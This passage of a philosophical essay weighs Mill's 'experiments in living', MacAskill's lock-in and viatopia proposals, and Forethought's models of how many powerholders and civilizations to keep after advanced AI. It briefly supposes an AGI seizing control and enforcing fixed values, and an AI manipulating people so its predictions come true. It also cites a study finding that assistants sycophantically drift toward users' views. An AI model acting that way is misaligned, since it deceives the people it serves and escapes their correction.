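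Mill thinks this loss is smaller than the benefit of agreeing on a truth, so he doesn't ask anyone to keep a dispute alive artificially. Instead, he asks teachers for "some contrivance" that would press the difficulties on a learner as hard as a real opponent would. He thought Socrates had done this superbly in Plato's dialogues, and that medieval disputations had done it less well. An AI might do it for everybody, for example by defending Spartan discipline to a sceptical student for as long as the student cared to argue. Mill says people should hear a view from those who really hold it, and an AI playing a Spartan presumably doesn't. But he accepts imaginary opponents where real ones are missing, and it would be monstrous to keep a real Sparta going to sharpen students' minds.

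It is hard to say what would show that people no longer need experiments. Agreement alone would not be enough, because Mill values it only when it comes from the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions, and rulers can produce it in other ways. The arrival of a very intelligent AI would not be enough either, because Mill's condition is about what people can recognize. He describes how the Catholic Church let its clergy read heretical books to answer them, while the laity took the answers on trust. People who accepted an AI's verdict on how to live without being able to follow its reasons would be in the same position as the laity.

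Successful prediction would be better evidence. If someone could predict how new ways of life would turn out, including what the participants would come to think of them, further trials would teach us little. But we would have to run trials to check the predictions. An AI that made one mistake in a hundred would have only about a 5 per cent chance of predicting 300 trials correctly in a row, so if an AI did this, we could be fairly confident that its error rate was below 1 per cent. Relying on that rate for the next way of life assumes that it resembles the 300 before it. It also assumes that the AI had no part in forming the participants, because an AI that had raised people to like whatever it said they would like would have a perfect record.

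Such a test could include a few hundred villages, but probably not a few hundred civilizations. Mill thought the stage at which differences of opinion stop being useful was "at an incalculable distance". AI may bring that stage closer, but a society that had already stopped experimenting would find it very hard to know whether it had reached that stage.

### Predicted and simulated lives

People have left an enormous amount of evidence about how their lives went, in diaries, letters, lawsuits and interviews. No person could read it all, but an AI might, and it could look for patterns historians have missed. It might then predict how a community would fare under a new combination of rules.

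Present systems can do a little of this. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, built profiles of people's values from their writing and used them to help language models predict answers to opinion surveys. For religion, the profiles raised the accuracy of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from 44.5 to 57.4 per cent. A stronger model may do much better, but predicting opinions people already hold in an existing society is different from predicting how someone would feel after thirty years in a new kind of society.

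Models also have trouble recognizing values. Kim and colleagues had several models score texts from −10 to 10 according to how far each text opposed or supported a value. The models gave scores with opposite signs 48 per cent of the time. Asking them to compare texts lowered the rate to 29 per cent and brought the results closer to human judgments. An AI that correctly predicted what people would say about their lives could still misread what they cared about.

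Simulation might eventually go further than prediction from records. If a computer could run a whole society, with all its inhabitants, through a thousand years overnight, researchers could change one law and run it again. They could also repeat Mill's experiment on himself with a control group, by simulating a thousand identical Mills aged twenty, giving Wordsworth's poems to half of them, and comparing how many in each group recovered.

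However, Mill's evidence was partly first-person, as Anderson's reading of his crisis emphasizes. If the simulated Mills feel the emptiness he felt, the simulation is itself an experiment in living, and it contains a thousand breakdowns. If they don't, the simulation shows only what they do and say, and the real Mill's breakdown wasn't visible in his outward behaviour.

This reply is a little too simple. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can warn a patient how much it will hurt, because earlier patients have described the pain. Similarly, a simulation without feelings might correctly predict what Mill would later write in his *Autobiography* by using evidence from other people's lives. This method could work well for a new society made of familiar parts, such as one that combined monastic poverty with elected government, but it would work badly for values that nobody has ever lived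 by. Predictions about those would have to come from a detailed model of the mind, and the more detailed the model, the harder it would be to rule out that it has experiences of its own.

AI could probably finish some of the experiments without anyone living them. It could do this most safely for those closest to lives people already know, while the stranger ones would still need someone to live them.

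If simulated people can suffer, experimenting on them is harder to justify than founding a village. Mill's experimenters act at their own risk, and dissatisfied villagers can leave. Simulated people didn't choose to take part and have nowhere to go, and the operator can erase them or make them start again. Nobody else learns the results unless the operator publishes them. A simulated civilization would also count as a real one in deciding what to preserve, and switching it off after the experiment might kill everyone in it.

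People might also be unable to use the results. Mill observes that nobody grasps the full meaning of some truths until they learn it from personal experience. A man ruined by some folly remembers a proverb he has known since childhood, and realizes that it would have saved him if he had felt its force earlier. An AI's account of the best way to live might be correct and still affect its readers as little as the proverb affected him before his ruin. Mill adds that the man would have understood much more if he had often heard people who understood the proverb argue about it. Good teaching could therefore help, though Mill doesn't think it could fully replace experience.

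### MacAskill's exploratory world

MacAskill worries that the opportunity to experiment will end too soon. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of his 2022 book, lists three ways he thinks this could happen. People might establish a world government, an AGI might dominate the world and carry out a fixed set of rules, or the first settlers in space might set lasting laws and a lasting distribution of power. He compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools. Mill felt a similar urgency about conformity, writing that people can resist it successfully only in its earlier stages.

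MacAskill proposes a morally exploratory world, which keeps as many options open as it can. According to *Reason*, he thinks free speech would help better ideas spread and fairly free migration would let people leave bad societies for better ones. He also favours charter cities, which have their own laws and could try out different economic and political systems. In passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill adds that reason, reflection and empathy should drive moral change, since a society can grow faster or have more children without being morally better. He also considers international rules, modelled on antitrust law, to prevent any country from becoming too populous.

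He proposes, as an ideal, a "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and can debate how to live. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or spreading to other stars.

This is Mill's argument from learning, but applied only for a limited time. MacAskill has since written that the core idea of his exploratory world is that free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time. Such a world would start with many societies but might not keep them. He also describes an outcome in which people never agree but work out their own visions of a good society and trade, so that everyone gets most of what they want. That could preserve many value systems for a very long time, though as a compromise between their supporters and not because anyone wanted variety.

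Migration is less reliable evidence than the proposal requires. MacAskill lists immigration among the ways one culture becomes more powerful than another, and people move for wages, safety or family as well as for better values. If a million people move from a poor, kind society to a rich, harsh one, wealth may be the only reason. Observers would learn more by comparing societies of similar wealth, or by asking the migrants years later what they missed.

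Hanson supports more experiments with policies and institutions, but doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much or will in the future. His more serious objection is to the powers MacAskill's plan would require, because an organization strong enough to hold the whole world in a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might also be strong enough to make its own values permanent. Hanson expects competition to make values converge eventually, but thinks central regulators would make them converge much faster.

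MacAskill recognizes part of the difficulty, which he calls the lock-in paradox: people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that competition alone would not work, because the values that produced the greatest military power would suppress the others. He and Hanson may both be right, since the strongest competitor could eliminate variety if no authority restrained it, and such an authority could do the same.

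Two of Hanson's other points are weaker. He says that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. But a bad regime that lasted that long would still do serious harm. He also thinks a permanent takeover requires "foom", in which one AI's abilities suddenly outgrow everyone else's, and he considers this unlikely. But the dominant power in MacAskill's later example, which uses AGI to enforce its constitution, could have become dominant without foom, through an alliance or a slow economic lead.

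### The institutions that keep a world plural

MacAskill's model of an open period is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed before the culture became harder to change. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that historians also call this era the Warring States period. China had no empire then, a condition Schliesser thinks is good for pluralism. He sees the same combination of constant war and intellectual fertility in Machiavelli's Italy.

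Schliesser doesn't conclude that pluralism requires war. Max Weber attributed pluralism to an advanced division of labour. Plato and the medieval philosopher al-Farabi seem to have attributed it to the variety of human passions, which flourish in democracies with free speech and no uniform schooling. Schliesser complains that MacAskill hardly asks which institutions create and sustain pluralism, and treats technology as the main cause of lock-in. Schliesser thinks technology has no built-in tendency to make values uniform. Writing, for example, preserved old ideas but also greatly increased the number of ideas people could express and pass on.

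Schliesser had already criticized the book's politics in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), objecting that MacAskill reduces "political experimentalism" to cultural and intellectual diversity. He also finds a tension in the case against world government, because MacAskill first warns that a great-power war might lead to human extinction and then praises military rivalry for the inventions it produces.

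The charge of neglect is somewhat unfair, since charter cities, free movement and limits on population are all institutional proposals. But each needs someone who can enforce it against a state with a large lead in AI. During the Warring States period, variety survived while no state could conquer the others, and it didn't depend on any ruler's approval. The First Emperor attacked it soon after Qin conquered the other states. If one power could absorb all the rest, free speech and charter cities would last only as long as that power allowed them.

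Schliesser's other criticism concerns people who don't want to explore. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023), he says that preserving a plurality of values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views too. He also asks who authorized MacAskill and his movement to legislate for humanity. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a more sympathetic review, agrees that openness is a controversial value that future generations might regret, but still regards it as the most prudent way to respect their autonomy.

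Mill and MacAskill could tolerate a village that bans foreign books and teaches its children that leaving is shameful, but it would contribute almost nothing to the learning they want, and free speech and migration might gradually empty it. A pluralist might answer that the village upholds a kind of reverence that open societies find hard to sustain. An exploratory world therefore favours some values over others. This is a real loss, but it seems acceptable because a world arranged to suit the village would deprive many more people of the chance to discover that they were wrong.

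### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal, which he calls "viatopia", in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* Viatopia is a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks a final destination, and "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopias have a poor record, and solving problems one by one gives little guidance when many enormous problems arrive together. He compares viatopia to the higher ground that lost travellers should climb to before they know where to go.

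As an illustration, MacAskill suggests that a viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any future a society might aim for, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. It would also preserve many possible futures, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. The long reflection and the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" are both possible viatopias. In a meta-utopia, communities pursue different ideals, people can leave any community, and no community can impose its ideal on the others.

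In a note, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A "best feasible" outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a very well-informed observer would judge today. If that outcome is worth 100 and failure is worth 0, a society with an even chance of each has an expected value of 50, so it qualifies. A society certain to reach an outcome worth 50 also qualifies, even if it has already locked in a single value system.

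The definition therefore requires neither openness nor diversity. MacAskill recommends keeping options open because he thinks this makes a very good future more likely, so variety is again a means to an end. Keeping options open may not require many civilizations. A single world civilization could keep good records and stay able to change course, at least until its members lost the ability to imagine alternatives, as Mill feared they would.

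Berlin's pluralism makes it hard to say which outcome is "best". For people who deny that value comes in measurable amounts, MacAskill offers another definition of viatopia, as a society that is very likely to reach a near-best outcome and very unlikely to reach an astronomically bad one. This still assumes that some outcomes are at or near the top. If a world of republics and a world of Christian commonwealths cannot be ranked against each other, there may be many outcomes that no other outcome beats. A pluralist could count a society as a viatopia if it was on track for any of them. Its members would still have to decide whether to settle on one value system or keep several, so aiming for viatopia postpones that decision and gives no guidance on how to make it.

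MacAskill also suggests that this period of reflection need not last long, because superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. Faster thinking would shorten the arguments, but a childhood would still take about eighteen years. If people learn what a way of life is worth partly by living it, the reflection will have to last as long as the experiments do, unless someone is willing to run them on simulated people.

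Stability is a problem for viatopia too. MacAskill wants its structures to be hard to overturn, which brings back the lock-in paradox. Forethought's *better futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open, and these might help. A treaty that banned settlement beyond the solar system for fifty years, and then lapsed unless every party renewed it, would restrain people without binding their descendants indefinitely. It would still depend on no party becoming strong enough to ignore the expiry date.

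### Whether present AI systems make people more alike

AI could also reduce variety without a takeover. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill distinguishes an AI's behaviour in rare emergencies, such as an attempt to seize power, from its influence in a vast number of ordinary conversations. Each conversation matters much less, but together they could change how well people reason and reflect on moral questions.

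The clearest evidence so far concerns writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, reviews earlier research and calls the support from controlled studies partial. Padmakumar and He found that people wrote more similar argumentative essays when they used a language model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser gave story writers ideas generated by a model, which made the individual stories better but more similar to one another. In the largest analysis, Sourati and colleagues examined 880,000 texts and found that language models made the writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same.

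The result about content matters most here, because people can express opposite values in the same bland prose. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites studies in which writing converged even when people used models from different companies, and describes this convergence as a structural property of current language models. If so, competition between companies would not be enough to restore variety.

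Other research suggests that much depends on how people set up and use AI. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who repeatedly interact with an AI assistant. It considers both shared and personalized assistants, and whether the writers' text influences how an assistant later behaves. It identifies conditions under which personalization can preserve differences between writers.

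A simpler calculation shows why this matters. Suppose people's styles have a standard deviation of 10 units, and a shared assistant moves everyone 5 per cent closer to the same centre each year. The third column adds new differences that people think up for themselves, with a standard deviation of 1 unit each year. In the last column, each assistant keeps to its own user's style, and nobody thinks up anything new.

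| Years | Shared assistant, nothing new | Shared assistant, new differences each year | Personalized assistants, nothing new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 10 |

With a shared assistant and no new ideas, the differences almost disappear within a century. A modest supply of new ideas stops the decline with about a third of the original spread remaining. But if Mill was right that people who rarely see diversity become unable to conceive it, the supply of new ideas would shrink along with the spread, and the third column would look more like the second.

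Personalization has its own drawback. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that assistants trained on human ratings learn to agree with whoever is talking to them. If an assistant agrees with a socialist in one conversation and a conservative in the next, the range of opinion in society stays as wide, but neither user's views are challenged. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 cases where values conflict and GPT-4o on 100. Both models tended to move toward the user's view and did poorly on a measure of whether they changed position for good reasons or gave in to pressure.

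Vishwarupe and colleagues call their test a small-scale illustration and acknowledge that someone has to decide which reasons count as good. Newer models may also behave differently. But if the pattern is common, personalized assistants would preserve a variety of opinions while removing the arguments that Mill thought kept opinions alive. He had hoped for a contrivance that would supply such arguments instead, and a developer could presumably train an assistant to argue back.

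There is also evidence that one model can express many different values. Kim and colleagues tested ten models against four theories of value and found that they could steer the models toward chosen values at chosen strengths, though unevenly. Uniformity therefore results partly from how developers train and deploy a model. But steering is limited to a list of values that somebody has already chosen.

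*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) calls one version of this problem "ontological flattening", in which designers turn contested local meanings into a few fixed technical categories that the people affected cannot easily challenge. In one of its cases, a project with 30 community organizations collected 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers used majority votes to train an image generator. People preferred the new images to the old ones more often than not, so the process worked in one sense. But participants judged many pairs neutral, which might have meant that a street was good in two incompatible ways. A simple preference for one image over another can't record that.

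These studies looked at essays, stories, survey answers, conversations and pictures, mostly over short periods. None measured whether civilizations, or even individuals, came to live for the same ends. Civilizations could share a prose style and still disagree about glory, humility and God. Better evidence would come from following communities for decades to see whether those that share an assistant become more alike than those that use different ones in how they raise children, spend their time and make their laws.

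Even strong evidence that values were growing more similar would not show that they were becoming locked in. Mill noticed that conformity "does not preclude change, provided all change together", and gave the example of fashion, where people may dress differently next year as long as they all dress alike. A shared AI could keep changing everyone's opinions together for centuries, so that people had one value system after another but never two at once to compare.

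The studies are most relevant to how separate civilizations would get their AI. If ten civilizations closed their borders but all relied on copies of the same model for teaching and advice, they would still share an influence. They might stay more varied with open borders if each trained its own model on its own books and arguments, and let its citizens talk to the others' models too.

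## How many value systems are worth keeping, and at what cost

Neither Mill nor Berlin says how many value systems a world should have, and neither gives a reason to have as many as possible. Mill warns that "human life would become a stagnant pool" without the few people whose experiments improve on custom. He wants enough freedom for such people to appear, and his argument from learning supports further experiments only while people still learn from them. Under Berlin's pluralism, there must be enough civilizations to accommodate values that exclude one another, and two were enough in the six-value example.

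A cautious pluralist would keep more than one civilization with the same values. If each civilization has an independent one in five chance of collapsing or abandoning its values, a value held by one civilization has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. The chance rises to 96 per cent with two civilizations and 99 per cent with three. Keeping three copies of each of the two complementary civilizations would require only six in all.

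*The value of moral diversity*, an April 2026 post from Forethought, gives a much larger figure, but it counts people rather than civilizations. It estimates that the chance of a near-best outcome is highest with about 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders, the people who collectively shape the future, if any two of them differ morally about as much as two living people chosen at random.

### Why more powerholders might help

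Suppose each powerholder has a 0.1 per cent chance of holding good values, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N powerholders does is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 people and 99.3 per cent for 5,000. But if they get equal shares of the world's resources, the expected share under good values is 0.1 per cent whether there are five powerholders or five thousand. A larger group is more likely to include someone with good values, but each member controls a smaller share. If value grows in proportion to resources, adding powerholders helps only if someone with good values can trade for more resources, persuade the others, or teach them something.

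Forethought's main model relies on trade among three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to others, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of diverse, flourishing beings. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. Easygoers want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about the rest. When space resources are auctioned, easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, and the other two groups divide the distant ones at low prices. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

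If a powerholder is a bodhisattva with probability p and a rival with probability q, the expected value is

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

The first factor is the average share that bodhisattvas get if anyone wants the distant galaxies, and the second is the chance that anyone does. If each kind makes up one person in 10,000, the formula gives bodhisattvas an expected share of 9 per cent with 1,000 powerholders, 43 per cent with 10,000 and 50 per cent with 100,000. Adding more people after that makes almost no difference.

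Nobody knows the real rates, but Forethought guesses that 0.1 to 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of the people who meet both conditions start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these guesses gives a share of people who meet all three conditions that ranges from one in a million to one in four. Because the range is so wide, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds a roughly similar amount of expected value, up to about a million powerholders.

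Another benefit comes from moral public goods, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines as things many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose a person gets 1 unit of satisfaction from each unit she spends on her own project, and m from each unit that anyone spends on a shared cause. If N people with one unit each switch to the shared cause, each gets mN instead of 1, so the deal is worthwhile when N is greater than 1/m. If m is a thousandth, the deal needs more than a thousand participants. Forethought thinks m could be as low as a millionth, so this benefit also keeps growing until there are about a million people.

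One of the examples in Forethought's post is mistaken. Ten people from ten nations value copies of themselves at 1, national glory at 0.8 and "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure, at 0.11. They agree to fund hedonium because each then gets 10 × 0.11 = 1.1, more than the 1 from funding copies of themselves. Forethought claims that twenty people, two from each nation, would pair off and fund national glory instead. But each person would get only 1.6 that way, compared with 2.2 if all twenty funded hedonium. The example works if all ten newcomers come from one nation, since its eleven members could then get 8.8 each from national glory. So whether a larger group funds what everyone shares depends on both its size and how evenly its members are spread among factions.

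A larger group of powerholders might also reason better. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, human or artificial, and Forethought expects most of the improvement to come from having ten to a hundred powerholders who can contradict one another. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who would have AI systems make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones. Such people might be as rare as one in 10,000, so this benefit could keep growing until there are about 10,000 powerholders.

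### Where the estimate comes from

In the model, the main drawback of a larger group is that it is more likely to include a "destroyer", someone willing and able to ruin everything, for instance by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would do this if they could. Its range for the best group size extends to a million because it doubts that a single person will ever have that power. If one person could do it, the best size would be about 10,000.

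A rough calculation supports that figure, assuming that rivals are as common as bodhisattvas and that each order of magnitude within Forethought's ranges is equally likely.

| Powerholders | Expected value if nobody can destroy everything | Chance of at least one destroyer | Expected value if one destroyer ruins everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 1% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 9% | 33% |
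| 100,000 | 45% | 31% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 56% | 22% |

When the calculation includes destroyers, the best number is about 20,000, but 100,000 is almost as good. The calculation gives a strong reason to avoid a very small group and only a weak reason to prefer one large number to another.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the number of rivals. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an earlier Forethought essay, offers a rough guess that if one person in 10,000 has the relevant altruistic preferences, such people would make up only about ten in 10,000 of those who always want more resources. That implies that one powerholder in ten wants the distant galaxies for something. Bodhisattvas would then achieve about 0.1 per cent of the possible value, and extra powerholders would stop helping after the first few dozen. The later post accepts that bodhisattvas achieve little when more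 than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, and relies on moral public goods in that situation. The case for a million powerholders may therefore depend on whether people would fund causes that each of them cares about only slightly.

It also matters whether the powerholders' values are independent. If the 1,000 powerholders in the first example belonged to ten blocs, each with a single outlook, the chance that at least one of them held good values would fall from 63 to 1 per cent. Forethought recognizes this problem, especially for small groups that seize power together, such as employees of one AI company, and concludes that preventing coups by small groups is particularly important.

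The post also sets aside some reasons to spread power more widely. Extreme concentration is unfair, coups are illegitimate, and the people who win power struggles may have worse values than average. Forethought thinks these reasons would raise the best number.

It also assumes that the correct moral system is linear in resources, so that twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, a single ruler with a 0.1 per cent chance of good values still gives an expected value of 0.1 per cent of the maximum. But a thousand powerholders with equal shares, each with that same chance, give about 2.4 per cent, even if they never trade or talk, because a small share of resources under good values produces a disproportionate amount of value. The diversity argument needs a similar premise to justify preferring a new kind of value to more of an existing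 one.

Berlin would question the idea of a correct moral system. If many values are real, a rival who keeps a galaxy untouched may be preserving something good, but that good has no value in the model.

Even if the figure is right, it is a number of powerholders, not civilizations. A hundred thousand powerholders could live under one government and send their children to the same schools, while ten civilizations with one ruler each would have only ten powerholders. Someone who accepts Forethought's estimate has a reason to spread power among many people, but needs another argument for dividing them into separate civilizations.

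### Trade between value systems

Through trade, people with different values can each get most of what they want while giving up little, if they want different things. In an example from Forethought's 2025 essay, most people want an ordinary utopia and would be content with the Milky Way, while a few total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible. If the utilitarians get the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. People can also trade promises. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about littering, he can agree to recycle in exchange for her not dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved.

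Similar values may be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two groups that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, compete for the same resources and have little to offer each other. Either could make a better bargain with people who mostly care about nature. So a few value systems whose followers want different things might coexist more easily than many whose followers want to use the same resources in different ways.

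Keeping modest civilizations need not take a large share of the available resources. If each of a thousand civilizations needed a millionth of everything within reach, together they would need a tenth of one per cent. The essay recommends giving small shares to views that are easy to satisfy, since this leaves the others with almost as much.

But trade doesn't always preserve variety. The essay suggests that people who value only bliss and people who mostly value wisdom could agree to create one society whose members are both blissful and wise. Both groups might be delighted, but there would be one kind of civilization where there could have been two. In Berlin's terms, nothing is lost if both values survive at full strength. Glory and humility could not be combined this way, because a compromise would weaken both.

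The essay predicts that superintelligent AI will make bargaining easy and contracts reliable. It also warns that a majority might ban what a minority values most, and that trade cannot advance the correct view if nobody with power holds it. If each party wants unlimited resources for one very specific use, trading may leave them little better off than keeping their own shares.

### Threats

Differences in values also make extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never had any power.

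Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage, because some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than goods of equal weight. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources well and each per cent adds 1 unit of value. If the last per cent goes into carrying out threats and does 100 units of harm, the total is −1. People with good values may lose even if nobody carries out a threat, since they are less likely to make threats and may keep giving up resources to prevent them.

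Ten civilizations form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Each pair can trade or extort, and which of these increases more depends on what the parties can enforce. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats in much depth, and isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that such a system would last. An authority strong enough to stop every threat would bring back the lock-in paradox. Complete isolation would prevent most extortion, but also trade and learning.

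### Cruel civilizations

A world that keeps many value systems may have to keep some cruel ones. Defenders of moral diversity usually make an exception for these. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel summarizes Bailey and Nguyen's case for diversity and adds that it holds only within reason and that Nazis are not welcome. Gray's moral minimum also excludes the worst regimes. But anyone who makes such an exception has to say who may enforce it.

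Suppose each new civilization has a 5 per cent chance of turning out cruel. With a single civilization, there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone lives under cruelty. With a hundred, the chance that at least one is cruel rises to 99.4 per cent, but it is almost impossible that all of them are. If the hundred are equal in size, the expected share of people living under cruelty is still 5 per cent. Having many civilizations also means that outsiders could take in refugees. But founders who tried to make a hundred civilizations as different as possible might well raise the risk above 5 per cent, since cruelty is one way for a civilization to differ from the others.

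Mill discusses when outsiders may interfere with a community, using the example of the Mormons, who had settled in the desert after mobs killed their founder and drove them out. He thinks polygamy violates the principle of liberty because it binds women while freeing men from any equal obligation to them. He nevertheless rejects a proposed "civilizade", a crusade to civilize the Mormons, and denies that any community has "a right to force another to be civilised". He thinks outsiders should not use force against a community that keeps the peace and lets its members leave, unless victims within it ask for help. Opponents may send missionaries and argue against polygamy at home. He adds that a civilization that could succumb to a barbarism it had already defeated would be too degenerate to be worth saving.

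The United States government partly did what Mill had opposed. As Forethought's essay recounts, it put heavy pressure on the Mormon Church, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation that plural marriage should end. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. Mill describes a similar case in a footnote, where the Parsees of western India gave up beef to satisfy Hindu rulers and later pork to satisfy Muslim ones, and came to treat both rules as their own custom. Pressure can create sincere convictions. If the Mormon women of 1890 gained from the change, a strict rule against interference would have left them worse off. But the same pressure could have ended a harmless practice just as effectively.

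Mill's conditions also give too much weight to the absence of complaint. He says that polygamous marriage was as voluntary for the women as any other marriage, because custom taught women to regard marriage as the one thing they needed. Ten years later, in *The Subjection of Women*, he treats such upbringing as a reason to distrust consent. Frank Lovett describes this change in an essay in *Mill's On Liberty* (Ten, 2009). In the later book, Mill points out that a wife who complains remains in the power of the man she complains about, and that girls are raised from their earliest years to live for others. Women who had hardly any other respectable way to live could reasonably choose marriage, but their choice did not make the institution just.

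The later argument is better. A Mormon wife who wanted to leave might have had no money, no other home and no way to take her children. For her right to leave to be effective, outsiders would have to offer her transport, a livelihood and somewhere safe to live, which they could do without invading Utah. They could also ask the victims privately what they want, because Mill's rule depends on victims having the opportunity to speak.

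In the same collection, Jeremy Waldron considers whether people might lose their claim to have their culture tolerated if it oppresses them, even if they choose to stay in it. He draws on Mill's argument that no one should be allowed to sell himself into slavery, because freedom can't include the freedom not to be free. But he warns against using this argument to justify intervention whenever outsiders think a culture is oppressive. The warning is sensible, because nearly every culture requires its members to give up some freedom.

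### Mill's exception for "backward" societies

Mill's rule protects fewer societies than his discussion of the Mormons suggests. He excludes "backward" societies, which he compares to children, until free and equal discussion can improve them. Until then, he says, they should be glad to find a ruler like Akbar or Charlemagne. He thinks every nation he needs to discuss passed this point long ago.

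Waldron reads the exception as a suspension of Mill's rule against paternalism, and so as something close to a defence of imperialism. He doesn't think it lets the rulers of a "backward" community oppress their own people. Even on this reading, the exception has serious faults. The adults in a society already raise families, argue about right and wrong, and govern one another, so the society is not a child. The would-be ruler himself decides whether a people is ready for discussion, and he has an interest in the answer. Mill himself worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Nobody can check whether a despot will improve a people until he is in power.

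The exception would be most dangerous if one civilization had far better AI than the rest. Its leaders could truthfully say that nobody else could argue with their AI advisers on equal terms, and conclude that everyone else was still in childhood. They could then use the exception in Mill's first chapter to justify the kind of takeover he rejects in his fourth. His rule about the Mormons is easier to defend without the exception.

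### Beings who never want to leave

All of Mill's safeguards rely on people who can become dissatisfied, so they may not work for artificial beings, or for people whose founders chose their dispositions. Forethought's essay warns that it will become possible to design digital minds that never complain and that willingly perform, and even enjoy, kinds of servitude that might still be bad. Even if a civilization of such beings let its citizens leave and let anyone interview them in private, nobody would leave or ask for help, whether their lives were excellent or terrible.

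If the beings suffer but still want to stay, outsiders have a clear reason to object, though they would need evidence other than the beings' own testimony. The case is harder if the beings enjoy their lives. A hedonist would have little to object to, but on the perfectionist reading of Mill, the servants lack part of happiness because they never direct their own lives. Lovett suggests another reason to object. He thinks Mill was wrong to treat freedom as the absence of interference, because a slave with a kindly master may face very little interference. If freedom means not being under anyone's arbitrary power, the slave is unfree however well the master behaves, and so are the contented servants.

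Outsiders could add to Mill's list the condition that members must be able to come to want to leave. They might test this by letting a random sample of citizens live elsewhere for some years. If some stayed away and others went home, observers could learn something from both choices. If all of them went home from every kind of society, however good, the outsiders would have reason to suspect that the founders had made leaving unthinkable. This would be evidence but not proof, because people can also be very strongly attached to home.

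It is much less clear what outsiders should do after such a test. Outsiders could make the servants want freedom only by changing the servants' minds against their will, which is close to what they accuse the founders of doing. Destroying the civilization would be worse. Mill's rule against forcing a community to be civilized protects people who already have lives of their own, so it gives founders no right to create beings who can't want to leave. Other civilizations could refuse to recognize or trade with any founder who planned to create such beings, but they would have to refuse before the first one existed.
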